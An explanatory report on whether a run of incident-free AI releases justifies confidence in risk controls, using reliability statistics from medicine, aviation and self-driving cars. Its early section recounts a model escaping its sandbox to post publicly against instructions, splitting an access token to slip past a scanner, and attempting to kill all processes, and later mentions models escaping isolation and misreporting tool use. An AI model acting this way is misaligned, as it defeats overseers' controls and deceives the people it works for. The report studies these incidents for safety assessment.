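# How a record of safe deployments can inflate AI developers' confidence in their risk controls

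## What a safe record is and why developers rely on it

Suppose a company that develops advanced AI models has made twenty releases without a serious incident and must decide how much to trust its risk controls for the twenty-first. Those twenty releases are its safe record, meaning a run of releases or uses in which nobody noticed a serious failure. Its risk controls are everything it relies on to prevent serious harm, including its training methods, filters on requests and answers, monitoring, isolation of models under test, and security across the whole operation. The new model is more capable than the earlier ones, and customers will let it do more. Nobody at the company can prove that the controls will work this time, but they seem to have worked so far.

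Developers have good reason to consider a record of safe deployments, but they could easily rely on it too much, and a company with a product to sell has an incentive to. It is unclear how much such a record proves, and whether success itself leads people and organisations to trust it more than they should.

### How a model reaches the public

The public is usually the last to use a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's development and release into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model trains and runs in an isolated environment with no internet connection during research. Employees then start using it for ordinary work, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages,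 source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI treats this as a large change in risk because the model can now affect the systems the company runs on.

OpenAI considers what employees observe when deciding whether to release a model. Before general release, it runs more tests, attacks its own safeguards with automated tools and, for the most capable models, brings in outside testers. It also reviews the alerts that monitoring raised during staff use. Each move to the next stage follows a safety review of both the model and the controls. OpenAI offers its stronger tools for cyber defence and the life sciences only to professionals it has vetted.

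Staged deployment is the general term for releasing a system to successively larger groups or for riskier uses, with a decision between stages. OpenAI's term, "iterative deployment", also covers releasing a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last.

Every stage adds to the record, but some add more than others. How much a stage adds depends on exposure, the number and kind of occasions on which a system could have failed, which a count of releases measures poorly. A model that has answered a billion requests for recipes and homework help has had enormous exposure of one kind, but none to a job that runs overnight with administrator access to a company's servers.

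### Where the record enters the paperwork

Developers increasingly document why they think a model is safe enough, and these documents mention the record of safe deployments. The most demanding format is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In industries that use safety cases seriously, engineers start writing one when development starts and keep revising it until the system is retired. AI developers do not yet do this. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star"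 and said they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the catastrophic risk from its models and safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promises one every three to six months. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), each report covers every model the company has released to the public, plus any internal model that it judges could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Unlike a system card, which is released with a particular model and describes it, a risk report covers the company's overall position. It must set out the threats considered, the evidence on what the models can do, the controls in place, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The policy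 requires outside review when a report covers models past a high threshold for automating AI research and the company has redacted much of the important content. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which receives the reports alongside the board, can also require a review, which may stay private. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

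Past performance is a formal input in documents like these. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists data from operation in the field as one kind of evidence a safety case can use, and comparison as one kind of argument. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's risk assessments draw on monitoring after release, investigations of serious incidents and insights from other deployed models. Anthropic has used the behavior of its earlier models to argue how far it can trust later ones.

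### Why watching models in use makes sense

The best argument for learning from deployment is that it works. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company allowed staff limited, monitored use of a model that could work on its own for very long periods, and the model misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had missed.

In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told it to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment that should have kept it off the outside network, and then posted the results publicly. On another occasion, a scanner blocked it for using an access token. It split the token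 into two disguised fragments and rejoined them at the moment of use, so the scanner never processed the whole token.

OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions through long sessions, and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions and can stop them. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new controls caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, so it restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour, since test conditions never exactly match real use.

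That seems right, though OpenAI learned from the failures. A month of trouble-free use would have given it no new tests and no new monitor. Such a month is weaker evidence. If the controls were badly broken, the model had plenty of chances to get past them, and somebody was watching closely enough to notice, trouble would probably have shown up by now. The absence of trouble is therefore some evidence that the controls are not badly broken, but that evidence weakens if the model has fewer chances or the monitoring is worse.

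People who agree that a safe record is evidence can still disagree about what it entitles a developer to do. In its 2025 statement of principles, quoted in a comment on *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI argued that gradual release helps safety because real use reveals threats and guides the next round of safety research. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the statement subtly tipped the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, Fortune (2025) reported. The disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Twenty safe releases nearly settle the matter if the burden falls on whoever wants to hold a model back. If it falls on whoever wants to release, those releases are only part of the evidence, and the company must still explain why its controls should work on this model.

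Older industries expect an explanation of why a system is safe. Feakins and colleagues observe that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they don't crash when tested. They complain that safety cases for frontier AI too often amount to saying that the developer looked for problems and found none. The complaint is fair, but an engineering argument is hard to make for AI. As *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out, aviation and nuclear engineers work with stable designs and known ways of failing, whereas an AI model's abilities emerge unpredictably from its training. Developers are therefore more tempted to rely on their safety record, even though the same unpredictability makes that record a worse guide to the next model.

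### What can lie behind a clean record

A developer hopes that its safe record is the result of sound controls, meaning that the filters caught what they should have, the training held up under pressure, and both would do so again.

The company may instead have been lucky, with a hole in its controls that nothing has gone through yet. This kind of luck need not be random. Before OpenAI's persistent model, models that ran into the limits of a sandbox stopped and went back to the user. Anyone reading the sandbox's record then would have seen a barrier that worked, but it worked partly because the models gave up so easily.

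A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a last barrier. OpenAI's replay includes a small example among the actions that the new controls missed. The model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine it was using, but the command timed out before it ran. OpenAI rated this as low in severity, so it was hardly a near catastrophe, but it resembles a near miss because no damage followed and the safeguards were not the reason. Developers who count only damage would record it as a success.

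The remaining possibility is that something did fail and nobody noticed. A safe record includes only what people saw, so its value depends on the detection probability, the chance that a failure would be noticed if it happened. Some failures are almost certain to be noticed. If a model deletes a customer's database, the customer will report it. But someone who coaxes dangerous instructions out of a model in innocent-looking pieces has no reason to report it, and someone who steals a copy of a model's files has reason to hide it. OpenAI wrote that it had "not observed any serious circumvention of safeguards" in the weeks after it restored access to its long-running model. This wording is careful because it claims only what OpenAI observed. Saying that there was no serious circumvention would also imply that the monitoring was good enough to detect it.

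Each of these explanations can produce the same twenty releases, and a real record is probably a mixture. One corrective is to look beyond the record to the base rate, which is how often failures occur in comparable systems. A developer that judges only from its own twenty successful releases ignores that rate, a mistake called base-rate neglect. The base rate for frontier models is hard to pin down, because there are few comparable systems and companies choose much of what they disclose, but it is not zero. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts how models escaped isolation during the company's own cybersecurity tests in 2026 and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases of models reaching real organisations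 during evaluations.

### Misreading the record and relaxing because of it

A company can get its record wrong in its head or in its habits, and it helps to keep these apart.

A company makes a mistake of inference when it believes that twenty releases without incident show a lower risk than they do. This can happen even when staff run every test and read every alert. They can still put the chance of a serious failure at one in a million when the evidence supports nothing better than one in a hundred.

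A safe record can lead developers to relax their safety habits. Fewer people read the alerts, a test dropped from the schedule in a hurried week never comes back, and the money for outside testers goes to something else. This can happen without any false belief, and the same staff might still give a sensible estimate of the risk if someone asked. This loss of vigilance or safety effort is called success-induced complacency when past success causes it. The term doesn't cover slackening for other reasons, such as tiredness or a competitor's upcoming release.

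Hubris and normalisation of deviance are related ideas from other fields. In management research, hubris is executives' exaggerated confidence in their own judgement. Hubristic executives trust themselves more than the filters, and may work extremely hard at something too risky. Normalisation of deviance, a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is the gradual acceptance of a departure from standards because nothing has yet gone wrong. For example, a team might ship one model with its review half finished, as an exception. If nothing goes wrong, the team might repeat the exception until, by the fifth time, it has become their usual way of doing reviews.

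These mistakes reinforce each other. A company that is overconfident in its controls has a reason to spend less on them, and once it does, its old record describes controls that no longer exist. Cutting monitoring is even worse, because the company becomes less likely to detect failures and its record appears to improve.

Relaxing a control is not always complacent, however. OpenAI says it made the first version of its new safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tuned them to interrupt users less, without weakening them. That may well be sensible, because a control that keeps halting harmless work will annoy people into working around it. But an outsider who saw only that interruptions had fallen could not tell whether the control had become more accurate or more permissive, and the people tuning it may not always be able to tell either.

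The remedies also differ. Better statistical methods can correct a bad estimate, and rules about staffing levels can help keep people reading alerts, but neither remedy fixes the other problem.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the relevant evidence is not about AI. Statistical results on the mistake of inferring too much from a safe record apply to AI developers as much as to railways. One relevant method, conservative Bayesian inference, gives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with the few prior beliefs an assessor can defend. However, the simplest results assume that the system and the way it is used stay the same, and AI developers keep changing both.

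Experiments and field data can show how people behave after a success or a near miss, though the evidence comes from other lines of work. Studies of company acquisitions follow executives through repeated large decisions whose outcomes researchers can measure. An AI release resembles an acquisition in that senior people decide on it under pressure and have made similar decisions before, but the two have little else in common. Accident inquiries are a closer match because they deal with organisations that ran dangerous technology and trusted a good record. But investigators study organisations where something has gone wrong, so they cannot say how many others had the same habits and never had an accident.

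AI developers' own documents are evidence about the companies this report covers, but each developer chose what to include. The documents show the arguments a developer was willing to put in writing, which may not match how confident its staff felt. The incidents of 2026 are the most direct evidence on whether a safe record inflates confidence, but there are only a handful of them.

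## What a run without failures proves about an unchanged system

The easiest way to judge the twenty releases is to assume that the model, its risk controls and the way people used it never changed, and that each release had the same chance of a serious failure whatever happened in the others. No AI developer works like this, and applying a record to a changed system raises further problems. But if the record can't support a claim under these generous assumptions, it can't support it under realistic ones. A December 2025 message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, defends the simple calculation on those grounds, since people still claim great safety on far too little evidence and the calculation shows how overoptimistic they are.

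### The zero-failure bound

If each release has probability p of failing, the probability of n releases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A run of twenty releases without a failure happens 82% of the time if p is 1%, and still happens 36% of the time if p is 5%. If p is 14%, it happens about 5% of the time, the level at which statisticians conventionally stop attributing a result to chance.

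Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the exact 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of a serious failure per release, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For twenty releases without a serious failure, the bound is 13.9%, or roughly one failure in every seven releases.

The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. They give the rule for more than thirty cases. With twenty cases it gives 15%, a little above the exact bound, and by a hundred it is almost exact.

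The 14% means that if the failure chance were higher than that, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. It is not an estimate of the failure chance, which may well be far lower, and it does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the failure chance is below 14%.

The bound also falls slowly. A developer would need 299 clean releases to bring it down to 1%, and about 3,000 to reach 0.1%.

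*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that the rule of three's pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several probabilities. A developer that added up the bounds for ten separate dangers would get a much more pessimistic total than it intended. The rule also uses only the number of trials without a failure, so it gives the same bound for a scalpel and a language model with equally long records. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that background knowledge is especially valuable when no events have been observed, partly because the standard ways of representing ignorance then give conflicting results. It recommends that analysts state their existing beliefs candidly rather than aim to be conservative.

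### What twenty releases should do to a belief

An honest analyst would say what the company's controls might be like before looking at its record. To illustrate the reasoning, suppose the controls are either sound, letting a serious failure through in 0.1% of releases, or weak, letting one through in 5%. These figures are invented, and real controls don't fall into just two grades.

A company with sound controls has a 98% chance of completing twenty releases without a failure (0.999^20), compared with 36% for a company with weak controls (0.95^20). The record is therefore about 2.7 times as likely if the controls are sound, and by Bayes' theorem an assessor should multiply the odds on sound controls by that number. An assessor who started at even odds would end at 2.7 to 1, or about 73%. The record justifies more confidence, but it still leaves more than a one-in-four chance that the controls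 are weak, and a 1.4% chance that the next release will fail, which is fourteen times the 0.1% rate under sound controls.

Now suppose the assessor has good reason to think only one developer in five has sound controls. The record and the multiplier are the same, but the odds start at 1 to 4. Twenty clean releases then raise the probability that the controls are sound to only about 41%, so they are still more likely to be weak.

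Base-rate neglect means leaving out those starting odds. An assessor who knows the one-in-five figure but answers 73% after looking at the record makes this mistake, because 73% is right only for someone who started at even odds. People can also make a cruder version of the mistake by reasoning that, because sound controls would almost certainly produce a record like this, such a record almost certainly means the controls are sound. They mistake the 98% chance of a clean run given sound controls for the chance of sound controls given a clean run. They ignore both the base rate and the fact that weak controls quite often produce the same record.

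Ignoring the base rate can also lead to too little confidence in a developer's controls. If nine in ten developers had sound controls, the correct probability would be 96%, so 73% would be too low. Nobody has a good count of how many frontier AI developers have sound controls, so an assessor has to argue for a starting figure and then show how much the answer depends on it.

One failure would lower an assessor's confidence much more than the twenty successes raised it. Weak controls are fifty times as likely as sound ones to fail on any given release, so for an assessor who started at even odds, a noticed failure on the twenty-first release would cut the probability that the controls are sound from 73% to about 5%.

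These figures hold only if staff notice every failure. Suppose they notice only one in five. Weak controls still fail in 5% of releases, but staff see a failure in only 1%. With sound controls, they see one in only 0.02%. A company with weak controls would then have an 82% chance of seeing no failures in twenty releases. The multiplier shrinks from 2.7 to 1.2, so an assessor who starts at even odds moves only from 50% to about 55% confidence that the controls are sound.

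The answer depends most on how good the monitoring is at a company with weak controls. A company with sound controls has few failures to miss, so even if its monitoring were perfect, the answer would stay at about 55% as long as companies with weak controls noticed only one failure in five. This is worrying because a company that has neglected its filters has quite possibly neglected its monitoring too.

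The same sums give the number of clean releases an assessor would need to see before reaching 95% belief in sound controls:

| Starting belief in sound controls | Failures noticed | Belief after 20 clean releases | Clean releases needed for 95% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | All | 73% | 59 |
| 20% | All | 41% | 87 |
| 50% | One in five | 55% | 299 |
| 20% | One in five | 23% | 440 |

Poor detection increases the number of releases needed more than initial scepticism does. A sceptic needs about 50% more releases than someone who began at even odds, whereas a developer who misses four in five failures needs five times as many as one who catches them all.

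### How much testing very high reliability would take

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago, with much stricter targets. Critical systems on airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this target isn't excessive, since a fleet of a thousand aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years. They asked whether anyone could ever show that a piece of software meets it.

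They considered an observer who has no opinion about a program and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. Under one reasonable way of representing that ignorance, the chance that the program will run for a further t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). However long the program has run without failing, the chance of another failure-free run as long is therefore only one half. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first watch a billion of them, which takes about 114,000 years. The result for releases is nearly the same. If the observer starts with a similar lack of opinion, twenty releases without a failure give about a 51% chance that the next twenty will also be failure-free.

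Taking an observer's prior beliefs into account helps less than one might hope. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer concludes after a thousand failure-free hours that a program has a 50% chance of running a million hours without failure. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at nearly 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only about four percentage points.

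Littlewood and Strigini apply similar reasoning to a developer whose methods have always worked before. If all n of the developer's products have succeeded, and the assessor began with no knowledge of how likely success was, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For twenty products that's 21/22, which leaves nearly a 5% chance of failure. They think even this is probably optimistic, because the new product is likely to differ from the old ones, and because most developers have little quantitative evidence that their earlier products were as reliable as intended.

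Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached much the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would fail on average once in ten billion hours, so testing a single copy until it failed would take over a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years and yield one failure, too few for decent statistics. They found that testing can be practical for systems that act rarely. If a program handles one input a month and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the whole test takes about 16 days. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at that speed would save no time.

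Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for RAND, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This figure again comes from the rule of three, as three divided by 1.09 per 100 million. *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (2018), another mailing-list discussion, quotes the report's estimate that a hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

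These authors showed that watching a system can't establish high reliability in a reasonable time, not that high reliability is impossible. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their basic message but complained that readers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. Cheaper computing had meanwhile made enormous simulated tests practical, and the doubt was now whether the test equipment could reliably recognise a failure. This is the detection problem again, and running more tests does not solve it.

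### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian reasoning normally needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors can justify one, so they tend to pick a convenient curve. When the data contain no failures, the shape of that curve can largely determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains how it works for self-driving cars.

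The assessor starts by writing down only the beliefs she can defend, and the study uses two. The first is a degree of confidence that the car has met its engineering goal, a target failure rate well below what the public requires. The second is a lower limit on any real car's failure rate, because tyres burst even when the software is perfect. She should base her confidence on how many of the similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be as safe as intended. That proportion is a base rate, so the method includes the information that base-rate neglect leaves out.

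Infinitely many complete priors fit those beliefs. The assessor next chooses a claim, for example that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, and searches these priors for the one that would leave her least confident in that claim after the test. Zhao and colleagues prove that this worst prior puts all its weight on two failure rates. If the test produced no failures, one is the highest rate that still meets the engineering goal, and the other is just too high to satisfy the claim. Updating this prior by Bayes' theorem gives the lowest confidence in the claim consistent with her stated beliefs.

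The worst case is a system that only just falls short, because a much worse one would probably fail early. If weak controls failed in 20% of releases, twenty clean releases would almost rule them out, but controls that fail in 5% of releases could easily get through twenty without a failure. The worked example is a small piece of conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose an assessor can defend only the belief that there is a 50% chance that the failure rate is 0.1% or lower, and she wants to claim that it is below 5%. The worst prior for her puts half its weight on 0.1% and half on 5%, so after twenty clean releases she is entitled to at least 73% confidence in her claim.

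Zhao and colleagues set the engineering goal for self-driving cars at a hundred times safer than human drivers and asked how many miles without a death would justify 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as humans. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the goal has been met needs 69 million miles, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. RAND's figure of 275 million, calculated without prior evidence, falls between them. So a conservative method doesn't always require more miles, and a developer with strong engineering evidence needs fewer.

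That credit has limits. No amount of driving without failures can support a claim that the cars are better than the engineering goal, because the assessor gave no reason to believe it. The worst-case prior also depends on the claim. Someone who works out the worst case for one claim and reuses it for another, such as the expected number of deaths, can get a figure that looks cautious but is too optimistic.

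The case for candour still applies, because the result is a lower bound and not a best estimate. An executive weighing the benefits of a release against its risks needs the best estimate. But the lower bound seems the better test of whether a safety case supports a particular claim, because a developer can't raise it by choosing a favourable probability curve.

### When a clean run lowers confidence

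A developer can make the zero-failure bound much smaller by counting conversations instead of releases. Twenty releases without a failure give an upper bound of 14% on the chance of failure per release. If the same record covers a million conversations, the rule of three gives a bound of three in a million per conversation. But the smaller bound is valid only if the conversations are independent trials with the same chance of failure, which they aren't. A flaw in a filter is present in every conversation, and it may go untriggered in all million because no user happened to make a request that exposes it.

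The probability of failure also varies with conditions, and a pooled record hides this. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a machine-learning system that detects objects in street scenes. Across 24,650 chances to detect a person, it succeeded about 65% of the time, and the large number of cases made that estimate look very precise. In fog at dawn or dusk, it had only 22 chances and succeeded in five. These are ordinary detection errors rather than disasters, but a long run in easy conditions can likewise make a whole safety record look solid when the system has rarely faced hard ones.

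Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, analysed what happens when an assessor is not certain that trials are independent. Their model has two unknowns, the overall chance of failure and the chance of a failure immediately after another. If the two are equal, the trials are independent. If a failure makes the next one more likely, failures cluster. At the extreme, the system either works every time or fails every time, so a run without failures provides no more evidence than its first trial.

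The worked example can be extended to include a version of this extreme. Belief in sound controls still starts at 50%, but 45% now goes to weak controls that fail independently and 5% to weak controls whose results all go the same way, giving them a 95% chance of a spotless run of any length. Belief in sound controls rises to 70% after 20 clean releases and 90% after 100, but then falls to 79% after 1,000 and 34% after 3,000.

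This is because even sound controls should have failed about three times in 3,000 releases. A run with no failures is therefore unlikely with sound controls and far less likely with ordinary weak ones, which raises the suspicion that something is wrong with the run itself. Salako and Zhao suggest that the tests may have been easy by chance, that the procedure for choosing them may systematically miss the inputs that cause trouble, or that the mechanism for recognising failures may be broken. The sandbox that looked secure because earlier models stopped when they reached its limits was a case of easy tests.

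A failure or two can therefore restore confidence. One failure in those 3,000 releases would prove that the results can vary and that somebody can see them vary. In the worked example, it rules out the all-or-nothing explanation, and belief in sound controls rises to nearly 100%. In Salako and Zhao's full model, however, the assessor's doubt shifts to strong but imperfect clustering, and it can take a great many more successes to reduce that doubt. Confidence can then grow towards certainty, whereas an endless failure-free run would eventually have destroyed it.

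In a short record, a failure still counts against the controls. One failure in about twenty releases would leave the assessor only about 5% confident that the controls are sound. The effect appears only in very long runs, so it matters to a developer that counts conversations or hours of use, where an unbroken string of successes can be long enough to be suspicious.

Even a very small doubt about whether test results are independent can greatly weaken what a run without failures proves. Salako and Zhao give the case of a system that passes 100,000 tests without failing and might be very good but can't be perfect. If the assessor assumes the results are independent, she can be 99% confident that the system's chance of failure is below about 5 in 100,000. If she allows a 0.35% prior chance that the results are positively correlated, the bound at the same confidence rises to one in ten. In some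 of their cases, assuming independence makes little difference, so they recommend checking case by case. They also recommend collecting other evidence before testing starts to rule out the pessimistic explanations.

### When engineering evidence makes a modest record useful

The decline does not happen if the system might have no faults. A perfect system would never fail, so an endless run of successes is what an assessor would expect from it. Salako and Zhao's example is a nuclear reactor's protection system that is simple enough for an assessor to be 70% confident it has no faults. Her confidence rises with every success and then levels off short of certainty, because she can't tell from the data whether the system is perfect or only looks perfect under the tests.

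Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) build a theory of certification on the possibility that software has no dangerous faults, in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*. Suppose that engineering evidence justifies a probability q that the software has no such faults, and that otherwise it fails on each flight with probability f. The chance that it survives n flights without failing is then q + (1 − q)(1 − f)^n. The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first doesn't depend on n. If the evidence justifies 99% confidence that the software is free of dangerous faults, the chance that it never fails during the lifetime of every aircraft of that type is at least 99%, which no feasible amount of test flying could have shown.

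The record is then needed only for the remaining 1% chance that the software does have faults. An aircraft type may make perhaps a thousand test flights before certification and a hundred million or more flights afterwards, so the tests can't justify confidence in all of them. Rushby and colleagues argue that, at certification, the authorities need confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. If those months go well, the authorities can use the longer record to justify the next six, when the fleet is larger. This is the best statistical defence of relying on a safe record a little at a time, and it closely resembles staged deployment.

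The theory works only under certain conditions. Confidence that the software has no faults must come from evidence other than the clean record, such as a verified design. Otherwise, the developer is counting the same successes twice. It must also be realistically possible for the software to have no faults, and the software must stay the same while the record builds up. Rushby and colleagues offered the theory as a hypothesis to test, and proposed asking certifiers whether they found it plausible and what numbers they would put into it.

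A frontier model fails the second condition, since nobody believes such a model is free of faults. Salako and Zhao say the same of the machine-learning software in self-driving cars. Some of the safeguards around a model may come closer to meeting the condition. Zhao and colleagues base their strong starting confidence on simple safety systems that can stop a car and don't rely on machine learning, because engineers can verify those by conventional means. The closest equivalent for an AI developer is probably isolation, such as a training cluster with no route to the internet. Inspectors can check for a route directly, and a modest record without failures is then useful additional evidence. They can verify much less about a filter that is itself a trained model.

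Developers who stack three controls that each fail rarely can't assume from the start that all three will almost never fail together. That depends on the controls failing independently, and even a long test may not reveal whether they do. Butler and Finelli examined this problem for software written in several versions by separate teams. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two should fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if the true rate were once in ten million hours, a thousand times higher, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failures, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

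Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. A developer whose filter and monitor are both language models trained on similar data should expect some overlap in what they miss, so it can't use the product of their separate failure rates as prior evidence of how often both will fail.

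## How far a record carries over to a new model or wider use

The calculations so far apply to a system that never changes, but the twenty-first release is a new model, as most of the earlier ones were. It can do things its predecessors couldn't, and its users will try things that earlier users didn't. The company may also let it send emails or run code, where an older model could only answer questions. Any of these changes can alter the chance of a failure. Wider permissions can also make a failure more harmful, since a mistake that would spoil a paragraph in a chat window can delete a database if the model has access to one.

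The old record is still some evidence about a new model, because the company probably keeps many of the same staff, training methods and filters. In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving users about the use of tools. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, the rates of eleven changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and the other nine by less. Assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one gave a decent forecast. OpenAI's more elaborate method, which replays recent conversations with the new model before release, was closer in only 11 of the 20 categories and no better on average.

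An older model's record doesn't help developers anticipate misbehaviour that first appears in its successor. GPT-5.1 introduced what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. A newer model can also behave worse than its predecessor. GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories when OpenAI simulated its employees' coding work, according to the company's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

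A record of common misbehaviour seems to carry over fairly well to closely related models. Serious failures, the ones that matter for a safe record, are too rare for anyone to check whether the same is true of them.

### Confidence bootstrapping

The formal case for staged deployment starts from the possibility that the assessment before release was wrong. Suppose, as in an example from Strigini (2025), that 90% of newly certified airliner types have at most a one-in-ten-million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have a one-in-a-hundred chance. Someone who boards a new type runs a risk of about one in a thousand, almost all of it from the chance that the certifiers made a mistake. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, want risk assessments to account for this chance more explicitly, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima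 as cases where the assessors were badly wrong.

Safe operation reduces this risk quickly, because an aircraft type that bad would soon crash. In Strigini's example, the risk falls from one in a thousand to about seven in a million after 500 flights without an accident. But the people on those first 500 flights face a higher risk.

In confidence bootstrapping, the operator begins with as much exposure as the existing evidence can justify, and safe operation then justifies a little more. Rushby and colleagues' plan for aircraft follows this approach, with a small fleet for six months and then a larger one. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how large each step can be.

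Let P be the assessor's confidence, before operation begins, that the system has no dangerous faults. If it does have faults, it fails on each run with some unknown probability q. After n runs without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives the chance of m more as

(P + (1 − P) × E[(1 − q)^(n + m)]) / (P + (1 − P) × E[(1 − q)^n])

where E is the average over the values q might take. Nobody knows those values, so Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference and take the worst case. The result then depends only on P and on the ratio of future runs to past ones. They call the amount of future operation that an assessor can trust, at a chosen level of confidence, the "confidence horizon". The table gives their results for 95% confidence and applies them to twenty clean releases, as if the system never changed.

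| Prior confidence that there are no dangerous faults | Confidence horizon, as a multiple of past operation | Further releases after 20 clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.04 | Less than 1 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 4 |
| 82% | 1 | 20 |
| 92% | 5 | 100 |
| 93% | 10 | 200 |

How much further use a safe record justifies depends heavily on what the assessor believed beforehand. If good engineering evidence has already made the assessor 92% confident in an aircraft, a thousand test flights justify 5,000 more. Ten aircraft making three flights a day each would complete those in about five and a half months, close to the six months that Rushby and colleagues had in mind.

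A growing fleet reaches the end of its horizon sooner. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, a horizon equal to five times the fleet's past operation lasts about 1.45 times as long as the fleet has been running. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a manufacturer quadruples production after five years without a mishap. Its horizon drops from 7.2 years to 4.5, and takes about three more years without a mishap to return to 7.2.

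They also show how small the first steps might be. An operator who accepts a 10% chance of a mishap, and who starts out 80% confident that the accident rate is very low, can run one self-driving test car for a month, three the next month and nine the month after. If there are no accidents, those 13 car-months of driving justify another 39, or a little over four months for the nine cars.

### The assumptions that AI releases break

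All this assumes that the chance of failure stays the same. Bishop and colleagues say this is certain only if neither the vehicle nor the way people use it changes. They expect it to hold for a self-driving truck in a mine, because its operators avoid safety-critical changes, which would undermine confidence they paid a lot to build. It would hold for self-driving cars meant for the public only during the short periods between updates. AI developers are more like the car makers because they also update their systems often.

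If a developer can show convincingly that an update doesn't make the system less safe, it can treat the old version's record as the new version's, and any error will be on the pessimistic side. Anthropic's appeals to the continuity between its models are a step in this direction. Showing this may be feasible for a small bug fix, but with a newly trained model that has new abilities, the developer is still trying to find out whether it is as safe as the last one.

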